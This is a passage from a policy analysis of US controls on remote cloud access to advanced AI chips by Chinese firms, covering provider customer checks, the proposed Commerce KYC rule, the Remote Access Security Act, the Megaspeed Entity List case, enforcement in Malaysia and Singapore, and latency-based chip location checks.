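The reply is convincing for a rule like the November limit, which a provider can apply by adding up chips, but less so for rules that depend on what the chips are used for. To administer the recommender exemption, a provider needs at least network and chip readings, and to look for military work it would need to read files. The more a provider finds out about a job's purpose, the more it reduces the confidentiality that the billing approach preserves.

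Billing and network records also carry some risk, because a competitor could learn from them when a developer started a large training run, roughly how big the model is and when it went into service. Customers already accept that their provider has this information, but they have more reason to object if the provider must pass it to a government. Requiring providers to report only totals would expose less than requiring them to hand over the underlying readings.

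### Jobs divided among several providers

A customer can divide a large job among several providers, each of which sees only its own part. Shared reporting could reveal the total. If four unconnected providers each rented 250 B200s to the same Chinese developer, none would exceed the limit, but a central record would show 1,000 chips.

Competition law limits what providers may tell one another about their customers. Heim and Egan suggest that one-way reporting from companies to the government could ease that concern, since competitors would not see each other's figures. The government could also compare the timing of leases. Four leases that began in the same week and became idle at the same hour would suggest a single project more strongly than their total computing power alone.

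Such a record could not prove that the four leases were used for one job, because a company may have bought capacity wherever it was available. It also would not prove a breach of the November rule unless the data centers were linked. It would mainly help officials decide which customers to examine more closely.

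## What cloud providers can do, and what the law can require of them

A provider that suspects a customer of working for the PLA can refuse or close the account, because a private company can largely choose its customers. American law seldom requires this. The remote access rule requires some providers abroad to obtain a licence, but providers inside the United States have no general duty even to find out who rents their chips.

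To see how a provider's checks would work, suppose Lantern, the imaginary Singapore company with a Chinese shareholder on the Entity List, applies to an American provider that rents out B200s in both Japan and Virginia. The shareholder owns only 20% of Lantern but chooses most of its directors and has lent it the money for its lease.

### From application to contract

The Commerce Department asked the industry in 2021 what information it collected from new customers. Practices varied, but providers normally asked for an email address and a means of payment, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Those two details would not show the provider who directs Lantern, and Singapore's public company register would show only the listed investor's 20% stake.

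For a large lease, the provider can have Lantern sign a certificate naming its owners and anyone else with power over it. Lantern could lie, but a false certificate would give the provider a clear reason to cancel. Under Amazon's standard cloud agreement, customers already declare that neither they nor anyone who owns or controls them is on a list of restricted parties, such as the Entity List. Lantern could not honestly make that declaration, so the clause covers even a customer that passes every test based on names, addresses and shares.

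The declaration is weaker against resellers. A reseller with respectable owners can sign it truthfully and then rent the machines to a listed university. Introl describes tender documents in which Sichuan University planned to buy 40 million tokens' worth of access to OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, with a local company as the supplier. A provider in Microsoft's position may see only the supplier's name. The provider can forbid resale, or allow it only if the reseller gets the same declaration from its own customers and hands over their names on request.

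A contract can also rule out particular uses, such as military work or training models for someone else. Latham & Watkins advises providers to add terms that protect them if the government restricts remote access. Without such terms, if BIS refused a licence to a provider with a seven-year lease, the tenant could sue the provider for breach.

### Capacity limits, review and closure

Once Lantern has an account, the provider's software limits how many machines Lantern can start. Amazon generally sets this quota at zero for its most powerful AI machines when an account is new, so a customer who wants them must ask. The software enforces the quota without anyone monitoring it, so if the provider caps Lantern at 300 B200s in Japan, Lantern cannot start another one there.

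Suppose Lantern asks for another 100 B200s. At 36,000 TPP each, its 400 chips would total 14.4 million TPP, which is over the remote access rule's limit of 12 million. The rule applies to Lantern only if the computing is for a company headquartered in China, so the provider has to find out whether it is before raising the quota. It can ask for the shareholders' agreement and the loan contract, and it has much more leverage while Lantern wants more chips than it would with a tenant that already had all the chips it needed.

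If the papers show that Lantern trains models for its investor, the provider can close the account or suspend it, which stops the machines but leaves the files in place. Amazon's agreement lets it suspend an account immediately upon notice if the customer's use could expose Amazon to liability, and end the contract to comply with the law or a government request.

In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's content. So a provider can sometimes act on military use without reading a customer's files, but in this case Microsoft began its inquiry only after a newspaper investigation.

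When an account is closed, cloud contracts commonly give the customer a few weeks to retrieve its files, which in Lantern's case would include its model weights. A provider that wants to withhold the weights needs a contract that allows it to, and should expect a dispute over who owns them.

The provider's records may later be the only evidence investigators have. The EAR require exporters to keep records of their shipments for five years, but those records need not name a data center's tenants. A careful provider would keep Lantern's certificate and bills, the results of its checks on Lantern, and the IP addresses from which Lantern's staff logged in.

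### The customer-checking rule that Commerce proposed

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to make much of this compulsory, based on two executive orders. Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, required the department to write rules for verifying the identity of foreign cloud customers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, added reports on large AI training runs and duties for foreign resellers. Both orders relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. The declared emergency was hacking, which shaped the whole proposal.

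Every American company renting out infrastructure, including American resellers, would have needed a written customer identification program. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, it would have collected a name, address, email address, phone number and source of payment, and it would have logged the internet addresses the customer used. It would also have identified the beneficial owners, meaning individuals who held at least 25% of the customer or exercised "substantial control" over it. The "substantial control" criterion could have covered whoever directs Lantern, although Commerce was still asking the public how to define the term.

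The provider could have chosen how to verify customers, with documents or otherwise, as long as it could form a reasonable belief about who each customer was. It would have had to decide in advance when to refuse an unverified customer, when to allow limited use and when to close the account. It would also have had to keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it, and certify its program to Commerce every year, with a count of the customers it had failed to verify. Two years may be enough to trace a hacker, but the records could be gone by the time a model turns up in a weapons laboratory three years after its training.

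American providers would have had to ensure that their foreign resellers had programs of the same standard. Commerce could have requested a copy of any reseller's program, to be delivered within ten days. If a reseller did not fix its failings, the provider would have had to drop it within 30 days. These requirements would have helped with the Chinese intermediaries through which state-linked bodies sought Amazon's services, but the provider would not routinely have received the reseller's customer list along with its procedures.

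Providers would also have had to report to Commerce when they knew of a deal that could let a foreigner train a large model with potential uses in hacking. They would have had to name the customer and disclose that the training run existed. Commerce meant to publish the technical definition of such a model later and revise it as the technology changed. Foreign resellers would have had to file the same reports through the American provider.

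These duties would not have stopped Lantern from renting; only the proposal's "special measures" could have. After an investigation and consultation with other departments, the Commerce Secretary could have banned or set conditions on accounts for a foreign person or for people in a foreign country. The grounds were a pattern of using American cloud services for hacking or supplying them to hackers, so a missile institute that trained models but did no hacking would not have qualified. A measure would also have taken effect 30 days after publication, giving a customer ample time to download its model weights.

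The proposal also left a gap abroad, because Commerce decided that an American provider's foreign subsidiary was not an American provider. If Lantern had signed with the Japanese subsidiary, the checks would have applied only if that subsidiary counted as a reseller of its parent's services.

### The objections, and what became of the proposal

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members are mostly small and medium-sized hosting and network companies, asked Commerce to withdraw the proposal. It objected first to the scope, which included any service that provides basic computing resources and lets the customer run software "that is not predefined". The proposal did not define "predefined", and the coalition argued that the phrase could cover blog hosting. Commerce had said that the definition covered proxy services and the networks that store copies of web pages close to readers.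 None of these services has much to do with training AI.

The coalition also argued that a provider would have to check every customer to identify the foreign ones, since anyone online may be foreign. Commerce had tried to avoid this by requiring no further checks once a provider established that a customer and its owners were American. But it still expected reasonable diligence on anyone who claimed to be American, and the coalition wanted Commerce to state clearly how much would be enough.

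On cost, Commerce estimated that a check would take 20 minutes and $39. The coalition cited a 2022 survey in which banks reported spending between $500 and $4,500 on each customer review, and between 31 and 210 days. Bank reviews are probably more thorough than Commerce had in mind, but the complaint is fair for small accounts. At $500, one check would cost more than four years of fees on a $10-a-month web server. It has almost no force for AI clusters. At the price Tencent agreed to pay in Japan, 333 B200s would bring in:

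333 × $80,000 ≈ $26.6 million

A $4,500 review is less than 0.02% of that. A rule limited to large orders of AI chips would have avoided most of the coalition's objections to scope and cost.

The coalition's best evidence was a September 2023 report by the president's own advisory committee on telecommunications security. The committee found that identity checks of this kind would be unlikely to reduce foreign hackers' abuse of American infrastructure and might cause friction with allies. This finding applies poorly to AI training. A hacker needs a cheap machine for a few days and can replace it under another stolen identity, whereas a developer who needs thousands of connected chips for months has to negotiate with a provider and cannot easily start again under a new name.

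The coalition also raised legal objections. It doubted that IEEPA lets Commerce regulate dealings between Americans or the transmission of information, and it argued that Commerce could not define a reportable AI model by publishing a notice without first taking public comments. It suggested letting providers rely on a customer's own statement about what it was training. This would be simple to administer but would tell officials little about a customer willing to lie.

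Commerce has never finalized the proposed rule. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, lists it as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which was the basis for the training reports and the reseller duties. The identity checks and special measures were based on his own earlier order, so Commerce could try to revive them without waiting for Congress.

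In the meantime the government has imposed customer checks through chip licences. The January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires Chinese buyers of H200s to have "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) procedures, but no equivalent requirement applies to a company renting out the same chips in Virginia.

### The Remote Access Security Act

RASA would give BIS the power it lacks over remote access itself. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, after a House committee approved it 51 to 0, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). The Senate's version, S. 3519, is before its banking committee. An earlier bill passed the House in 2024 but died in the Senate.

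Neither version restricts anyone directly. Each would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, so that BIS could require licences for remote access as it does for exports. BIS would then have to write the rules, deciding which chips and customers they covered and how officials would judge applications. The two texts would give it very different amounts of room:

| | House text (H.R. 2683) | Senate text (S. 3519) |
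|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything subject to the EAR | Items on the Commerce Control List, which carry a specific classification |
| Customers | Any foreign person | Governments and entities of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, including Hong Kong and Macau, and persons under their jurisdiction |
| Services | Any network connection, including the internet and cloud services | Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) only |
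| Risk | The Secretary must determine that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy | Examples include training models for mass-destruction weapons, offensive hacking or abusive surveillance |

The House text would cover Lantern as a foreign company, but the Senate text probably would not, because Lantern's head office is in Singapore. It is less clear whether the Senate text would cover a Chinese group's Singapore subsidiary. According to IAPS's summary, the Senate definition covers entities "located or headquartered in" the named countries but, unlike the remote access rule, does not mention a parent company's headquarters.

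The House text defines remote access as access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis", but does not make clear whose negligence counts. The phrase probably refers to the provider, since a customer is unlikely to rent 400 chips negligently. If so, BIS could penalise a provider for careless checking, a stricter standard than the "knowledge" that the November rule requires.

IAPS concentrates on which services the bill should cover. The Senate text is limited to IaaS, so it would apply to a company that trained a large model on rented raw machines, but not if the company trained the same model on a managed platform. IAPS recommends adding platform as a service (PaaS), including managed services for developing, training, adapting or operating AI models. It would keep the Senate's limit to items on the Commerce Control List, so that BIS would not gain power over remote use of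 ordinary computers.

This seems right for training, since the threat does not depend on who installs the operating system. But the word "operate" in IAPS's suggested wording could cause trouble. A business that sends questions to a model over the internet arguably operates it, and that is close to software as a service (SaaS). Congress would have to define the difference between operating a model and using SaaS.

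Including SaaS outright, as the House text appears to, would let BIS control who may use American AI models. BIS could then have stopped a deal like the one Sichuan University planned, which involved no rented machines. It could also control much ordinary business software, because most of it now runs on other companies' servers. IAPS does not consider this a reason to exclude SaaS, and argues that Congress could use the bill to specify what BIS may and may not control.

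### The letter to Anthropic

BIS can also send a single company an "is-informed" letter telling it that it needs a licence. The agency does not have to write a rule first. The Commerce Secretary's letter to Anthropic about its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models was an is-informed letter.

According to IAPS, the letter covered sending or taking a model out of the country by any means. A customer in Singapore who types a question and reads the answer does not move the model out of the country, and under BIS's 2014 opinion such use is not an export. Anthropic shut off access anyway, perhaps because it read the letter broadly or because it thought a narrow reading was too risky.

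IAPS points out that the letter set no technical threshold for which models it covered, because it relied on the military-intelligence controls. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule has since removed the EAR's classification for AI model weights. Anthropic released successors to both models on 9 November 2026 and made the new Fable generally available. It is unclear whether Commerce withdrew the letter, granted a licence or confined the restriction to the older versions.

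This supports opposite conclusions about RASA. IAPS suggests that a clear power over SaaS would make the government less inclined to stretch controls written for other purposes. But a government willing to act worldwide on doubtful authority might act more often if its authority were clear, and the House text contains few limits beyond the Secretary's finding of risk. Supporters of RASA who care only about chips could avoid this risk by adopting IAPS's middle option.

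### Reporting a suspicion

A provider that comes to suspect Lantern may want to tell the government, but the sponsors of the Cloud Security Act say existing American privacy law prevents companies from disclosing customers' content or records to the government (IANS, 2026, *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act*). The bill, which Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced on 26 June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by customers tied to foreign adversaries.

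The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what companies that sell storage or processing to the public can disclose about their customers. It covers account records as well as files, and a federal appeals court held in 2011 that it protects foreign customers too. A provider may disclose information if the customer consents, if someone's life is in danger, or if it needs to protect its own rights or property. None of these exceptions clearly fits a provider that merely suspects a customer of training a model for a foreign army.

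BIS can subpoena basic account details, such as a customer's name and method of payment, but it first has to know which provider to ask about which customer. BIS could learn this from a provider's voluntary report. Providers could get around part of the difficulty now by having customers agree to such reports in their contracts, although a court might not accept a clause buried in standard terms as real consent.

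Moolenaar said the bill would "require" cloud platforms to protect national security by verifying their users' identities, but the measure IANS describes only permits them to report. If the bill does no more than that, it will help providers that have already found something they want to report, but it won't affect those that choose not to look.

Even a provider willing to report its suspicions might hesitate. A report that Lantern seems to be working for the PLA's intelligence bureau is also written evidence that the provider was aware of the possibility. If the provider kept Lantern as a customer, BIS could use the report to argue that it had knowingly supported a military-intelligence user. The provider would be sensible to suspend the account before reporting it, but the suspension might alert the customer and spoil an investigation. A bill would be more useful to investigators if it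 protected providers who kept an account open at the government's request.

### Chips on American soil

If BIS refuses the licence for Lantern's expansion in Japan, the provider can still offer the same 400 B200s in Virginia. It needs no permission to do so unless it knows that the work will support military intelligence or a weapons program that the EAR restrict. BIS announced the remote access rule as a measure against arrangements "involving data centers in third countries", and a rule based on exports could hardly have covered data centers in the United States. Two other measures would apply there, but one is a proposal that has not been finalized and the other is a bill that has not passed.

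The EAR sometimes treat remote access as an export. Latham & Watkins explains that a company storing controlled technical drawings on an encrypted server exports them when it gives someone abroad the password. The password releases the drawings, which are themselves controlled technology. But a login to a rented H100 lets the customer use the chip without giving them any controlled knowledge about it, so the analogy does not help BIS.

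Under its rules on support by US persons, BIS can already notify an American company individually that it needs a licence because an activity "could involve" support for military intelligence. A letter to a provider about Lantern would remove any argument over what the provider knew. But this approach would work for only one suspicious tenant at a time, and only where officials could plausibly point to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, so it would be a strained basis for barring every Chinese company.

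Chinese companies have obtained computing power through the United States for years. Gardizy reported in *China's Nvidia Loophole* that ByteDance was renting Nvidia's best chips from Oracle, and that China Telecom, a large state-owned carrier, had sought a similar deal with other providers. A Chinese company can also own the hardware. Introl lists an Alibaba data center in Virginia and a Tencent data center in San Francisco.

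The best figures come from the Center for Technology and Statecraft, whose December report Rogelberg describes. It attributes most of the American share of China's remote access to ByteDance, which it expects to be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 top Blackwell chips from American providers by the end of 2026. If these match B200s, their combined TPP is:

60,000 × 36,000 = 2.16 billion

That is 180 times the limit for a data center abroad. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 10,000 to 200,000 chips, but even the low end is 30 times the limit.

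Rogelberg also cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which expects Chinese spending on computing in American data centers to reach tens of billions of dollars by the end of the year. That is hard to reconcile with the Center's figure. At Tencent's price of $80,000 a chip, 60,000 chips would cost $4.8 billion and 200,000 would cost $16 billion. SemiAnalysis may be counting buildings or longer commitments, or the Center may have missed a lot.

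Some of this capacity may have little to do with Chinese AI laboratories. ByteDance still owns 19.9% of TikTok's American business, which needs computing power near its users. If the chips are used to recommend videos to Americans, the remote access rule would exempt the same work if it were done in Malaysia. Nobody outside the companies can say how many of the 60,000 chips are used this way.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them, which strongly supports the case for restricting remote access. But he also called remote access "a feature of the last policy" and denied that it was a loophole, which supports the providers' claim that the government knew what it was allowing. The committee, which must decide whether S. 3519 moves forward, is due to hear from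 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 17 December.

Even if RASA passes, a Chinese group might still be able to use American chips through a US subsidiary. The House text covers access by a "foreign person" from somewhere other than the chip's location, so it would cover an engineer in Hangzhou who logs in to chips in Virginia. But a Chinese group's American subsidiary is generally a US person under the EAR. Its American staff could train a model on the same chips and then send the weights to the parent company. Since November, the EAR have had no dedicated control on model weights.

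## Enforcing the rules on operators in other countries

An American court can order a provider in Virginia to hand over its records or pay a fine. It has far less power over a Malaysian company with no office, staff or bank account in the United States, even though the company's Nvidia chips remain subject to the EAR. BIS can limit such a company's future access to American technology, but it needs help from the company's own government for much other enforcement.

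### What Washington can do to a foreign operator

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 sets the maximum penalties. Anyone who wilfully breaks the rules faces a fine of up to $1 million for each violation, and an individual can also go to prison for up to 20 years. Without a criminal trial, BIS can impose civil fines of up to about $374,000 for each violation (the 2025 figure, which rises with inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

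For AI chips, the second limit is nearly always higher. Aolani's planned cluster in Malaysia would cost about $69,000 a chip. At that price, 1,000 B200s are worth $69 million, so delivering them without a required licence could bring a fine of up to $138 million. Such a fine would be much harder to collect than to impose if the company had no assets in the United States.

| Measure | What it does | Effect on a company with no US assets |
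|---|---|---|
| Licence conditions | BIS can make an operator name its tenants, report changes and admit inspectors | Strong before delivery, then only as strong as the operator's need for another licence |
| Refusal of further chips | BIS denies licences, or the manufacturer stops selling | Strong if the operator wants to expand |
| Entity List | Suppliers in every country need a licence to send the company items subject to the EAR | Strong for future supplies, but installed chips keep working |
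| Civil fine | Costs the company up to twice the value of the deal | Weak alone, though BIS can cut off exports to a company that does not pay |
| Prosecution | Can imprison individuals and fine companies | Weak against the company, serious for staff who travel |

The Chinese telecoms company ZTE paid a US penalty because it needed American supplies. In April 2018 BIS cut ZTE off from American goods, after finding that it had lied about punishing staff involved in illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks. In June it agreed to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and replace its board.

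A data center operator is less vulnerable to a supply cutoff than ZTE was. A phone maker needs new parts every day, while an operator can keep renting out chips it installed last year. Losing access to spare parts and newer chips would hurt the operator slowly, and one with a single large cluster and no plans for another might accept that.

Prosecutors can also pursue individuals. Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil have extradition treaties with the United States, and Indonesia does not. But countries generally extradite people only for conduct that is a crime in both countries. Lying about where a server is going is probably a crime in Singapore, but renting the server to a Chinese developer is not. Extradition is therefore much more useful against smugglers than against companies that rent out servers.

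### Megaspeed

The most important test of these powers so far is Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that Malaysia has told its data centers to avoid. Liang (2026) reports in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* that the company started in Singapore in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023. Liang cites Bloomberg, which described Megaspeed as a Chinese gaming spinoff that became Southeast Asia's largest buyer of Nvidia chips. Megaspeed's affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025. At Aolani's price, that would buy about 66,000 B200s.

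The Commerce and Justice departments described their investigation of Megaspeed in a joint statement on 16 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Commerce opened an inquiry in 2024 after it detected suspicious activity while monitoring for diverted chips. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents visited the company with Singaporean law enforcement. They also interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

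According to Newsday's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), Singapore's government confirmed that it had conducted its own investigation into "potential false declarations" in customs paperwork for servers exported through Singapore to Malaysia. The servers may then have gone elsewhere. The police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence, but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role. Singapore has barred her from returning and is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

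The case became a political scandal in November 2026. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November amid reports of an affair with Alice Huang, whom some American officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. Nvidia's board voted unanimously to bring him back on 23 November, after consulting senior officials, as Orton reports.

That same day, BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed, its parent company Swiftdata and five other companies to the Entity List. BIS will review suppliers' licence applications with a presumption of denial. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to Alibaba and had a financial arrangement with a Megaspeed subsidiary. Alibaba said Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would pursue every legal avenue, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026).

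### What is established and what is alleged

Bot Mutiny notes that BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" of diversion and did not find that any diversion had happened. Bot Mutiny also found no reports of criminal charges against Megaspeed. Megaspeed denies breaking the rules and has hired an American law firm to count its chips and check its compliance.

Much of the coverage also mixes diversion of chips with remote rental, in which the chips stay in Malaysia. The two have quite different legal consequences.

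| Claim | Evidence in early December 2026 | Would it break American export rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed imported billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware | Bloomberg's reporting | Not in itself |
| It rented computing power to Chinese companies | News reports | Not clearly, before 19 November 2026 |
| Servers declared for Malaysia went on to another country | Suspicion in Singapore and Washington, but no public proof | Yes, if they went to China without a licence |
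| Alice Huang played down her role | A formal warning from Singapore's police | Not in itself |
| She worked with Chinese intelligence | Unnamed American officials; Reuters could not verify it and Beijing denies it | This is a question of espionage, not export control |

The Associated Press story in Newsday reports Megaspeed's rentals to Chinese companies as fact, but a photo caption accompanying McQue (2026), *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, describes them as suspected. If renting was all Megaspeed did, prosecutors would have a difficult case because of BIS's advisory opinions on cloud computing.

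If Megaspeed's ultimate parent were in China, the headquarters test could also have made its unlicensed purchases illegal, even if every chip stayed in Malaysia and served Malaysian banks. On paper, Megaspeed belongs to Swiftdata, another Singapore company, and both have the same sole director, a Singaporean. Liang could not find out where the director is, and a Straits Times reporter who visited Swiftdata's registered address found an interior design firm there.

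Singapore's government nevertheless describes Alice Huang as a former chief executive, chairwoman and "key controller" of Megaspeed. A supplier that looked up the company's head office and registered director would have seen a Singaporean business, like the imaginary Lantern. The police had to work out who really controlled Megaspeed, and they established only part of the answer.

### Why the listing took so long

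Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but BIS did not list the company until seventeen months later. The delay is the main issue in Treasury Secretary Bessent's quarrel with Commerce Secretary Lutnick. The joint statement partly answers Bessent by dating the start of Commerce's inquiry to 2024, but it does not explain why Commerce waited to restrict the company.

Lack of proof is a poor explanation for the delay in listing Megaspeed, because BIS can list a company on the basis of risk alone. Investigators sometimes wait to avoid alerting a suspect, but Megaspeed had known about the case since agents visited its offices. The weakness of these explanations makes President Trump's suggestion that Lutnick may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with China more plausible. A pause in other listings also fits that suggestion. *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling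 Scandal* (Faisal, 2026) cites Reuters as reporting that BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025, just before the trade truce with Beijing began.

Nvidia's own decision may have mattered more than the eventual listing because it stopped the company's direct sales to Megaspeed well before BIS acted. But an Entity List designation also binds resellers that already have stock, which a manufacturer's "no sell" list does not. Faisal found that Nvidia's directory still named Megaspeed as a cloud partner after the listing.

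### How much BIS can check

BIS relies on end-use checks to find out whether chips are where a buyer said they would be. An officer visits the site, compares serial numbers with shipping records and interviews staff. BIS completed more than 1,500 of these checks in fiscal year 2023, a record at the time. That total covered every kind of controlled item worldwide, from machine tools to aircraft parts.

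In 2025 CNAS noted that BIS had only one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia, the region that matters most here. Malaysia alone has 117 approved data center projects, some of them still under construction. An officer who did nothing else would have to visit one every two working days to see them all in a year. Congress has since raised BIS's annual budget from $191 million to about $235 million for 2026, which should pay for more staff, but new officers need training and the host government's permission to work.

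An officer cannot inspect a foreign company without the host government's cooperation, as the joint visit to Megaspeed illustrates. Since October 2022, BIS has used a timetable to pressure governments that block checks. If a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which makes exports to it harder. After another 60 days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List. This works on a company that wants American goods, even if it owns nothing in the United States.

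The remote access rule covers the activity that BIS's traditional inspections are worst at detecting. Checking who rents chips is harder than checking whether the chips have been diverted. An officer in Johor can count 5,000 chips in an afternoon if the operator cooperates, and finding all 5,000 is good evidence that nobody smuggled them out. But the count does not show who logs in. The officer needs leases, bills and login records to establish that, and possibly the records of a reseller in another country.

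The licence applications and monthly reports now required for chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil should help a little, because BIS will learn more from them about where new chips go. But reading them may take up the time of officials who would otherwise investigate.

### What Malaysia and Singapore control

Malaysia has controlled sensitive exports since 2010 under its Strategic Trade Act. In July 2025 it began requiring a permit to export, tranship or send through the country any high-performance AI chip of American origin. Companies must give the authorities at least 30 days' notice. The permit requirement applies to moving a server from Johor to Shenzhen, but not to leasing out a server that stays in Johor.

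Singapore's position in 2025 was that it had no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, but would not tolerate companies using deception to get around them. Its prosecutors applied this policy in February 2025, when they charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about where servers containing Nvidia chips would end up. The Megaspeed inquiry also concerns alleged false declarations. A Singaporean provider that truthfully told its suppliers it meant to rent chips to ByteDance would therefore have been hard to prosecute under these laws.

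Neither country's export law can therefore substitute for the remote access rule. Both governments can still hinder an operator through their control of land, electricity, planning approval and immigration, as Singapore did by barring Alice Huang.

### How they answered the November rule

Malaysia first responded by telling operators to comply. Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said on 18 November that the rule would give investors "clear direction", according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He had reason to avoid a confrontation because Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, and much of it depends on American chips.

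However, he was not sure what compliance involved. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that he asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and where data centers that serve third parties stand. The rule mainly covers those services. A day later, his deputy said that Malaysia would conduct its own review, under its own law, of whether anyone had re-exported chips (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*).

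Johari also wanted evidence before accusing anyone. He said that Malaysia had received none showing that data center tenants had re-exported chips. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that by 1 December he had told parliament that Malaysia did not know who was importing the chips and had asked the United States for a list. Officials would use it to record shipments in a public registry and check that the chips had not been sent elsewhere.

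The request is reasonable. A weakness of the American approach is that Washington expects Malaysia to prevent evasion, even though Nvidia, the server makers and BIS have better records of who bought the chips than Malaysian customs does. American law generally keeps export licence information confidential, but the Commerce Secretary can release it when that serves the national interest. A list would help Malaysia look for missing chips, but it would not show who rents the chips that stayed in the country. Malaysia would have to get that information from its own operators.

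Malaysia has told its data centers to avoid the seven listed companies, which The News International calls an order and CNA called advice. This could hurt Megaspeed sooner than the Entity List does. If a company keeps its servers in someone else's building, the building's owner can cut off their power, so a cooperative host government can stop the use of installed chips that BIS has no means of switching off.

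Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim set limits on this cooperation. He told parliament that Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips made there by American companies go only to the United States, but would not stop Chinese or other companies from investing and producing chips for their own markets (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026). His examples concerned factories, and he did not say whether Malaysia would object if a Chinese company lost its lease on a cluster of Nvidia chips in Johor. His remarks suggest, however, that Malaysia would resist if Washington moved from restricting American chips to restricting Chinese business in Malaysia generally.

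Singapore has been more cautious. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 24 November that his government did not want companies to use Singapore as a "conduit" for getting around American controls, and that it was still talking to American officials about Megaspeed. His statement commits Singapore to acting against deception, which it was already doing, but not to policing honest rentals to Chinese customers.

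### What BIS threatens to do to governments

The remote access rule also contains a warning for governments. In its summary of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security writes that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and consider several consequences:

- restrictions on imports from the country
- new licence requirements for sending it advanced chips
- a lower status for the country in the American export control system
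- Entity List designations and temporary export bans for the people and companies involved.

Malaysia and Singapore already face the second of these in part, because their companies now need licences for advanced chips. The next step could be to remove the exception for American companies, so that Microsoft or Google would need a licence to equip its own data centers in Malaysia. That would give Malaysia a strong reason to cooperate, but it would also penalise American investors such as Google, which has a $15 billion project there.

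Import restrictions have the same problem on a larger scale. Malaysia's semiconductor trade with the United States is worth 233 billion ringgit, according to The News International, and American manufacturers depend on it. Because restrictions would be expensive for both countries, a threat to impose them is believable if a government openly shelters smugglers, but much less so if a single data center has an undeclared tenant.

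The phrase "tolerate evasion" also leaves much to BIS's judgement. A government that refuses an inspection is easy to classify, but Malaysia's is harder because it tells operators to comply, investigates re-exports and asks for a list of importers, yet has no law of its own against large rentals to Chinese companies. If Washington treated the lack of such a law as tolerance, it would be asking Malaysia to copy American policy towards China, which is a bigger demand than asking for help with smugglers. Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil would have to weigh the same demand when deciding how closely to cooperate.

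### Chips that report where they are

Some members of Congress want to use technology to make up for the shortage of inspectors. A bill before the Senate would have the Commerce Department track AI chips to make sure they do not reach unauthorised places, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. Nvidia has developed location software that customers can choose to install.

One method relies on the time a message takes to travel. A trusted server sends the chip a question, and the chip returns an answer signed with a secret key that only it holds. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

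maximum distance = 200 km × delay in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. It could be in Johor but not in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but no signal can travel fast enough to make it seem closer. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, as long as nobody has extracted its key.

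Location reports could have settled much of the argument over whether Megaspeed's hardware had been diverted. If its servers had responded from Malaysia every day, the suspicion would have been hard to sustain. If any had stopped responding or responded too slowly, investigators would have known which ones to look for without waiting for a site visit.

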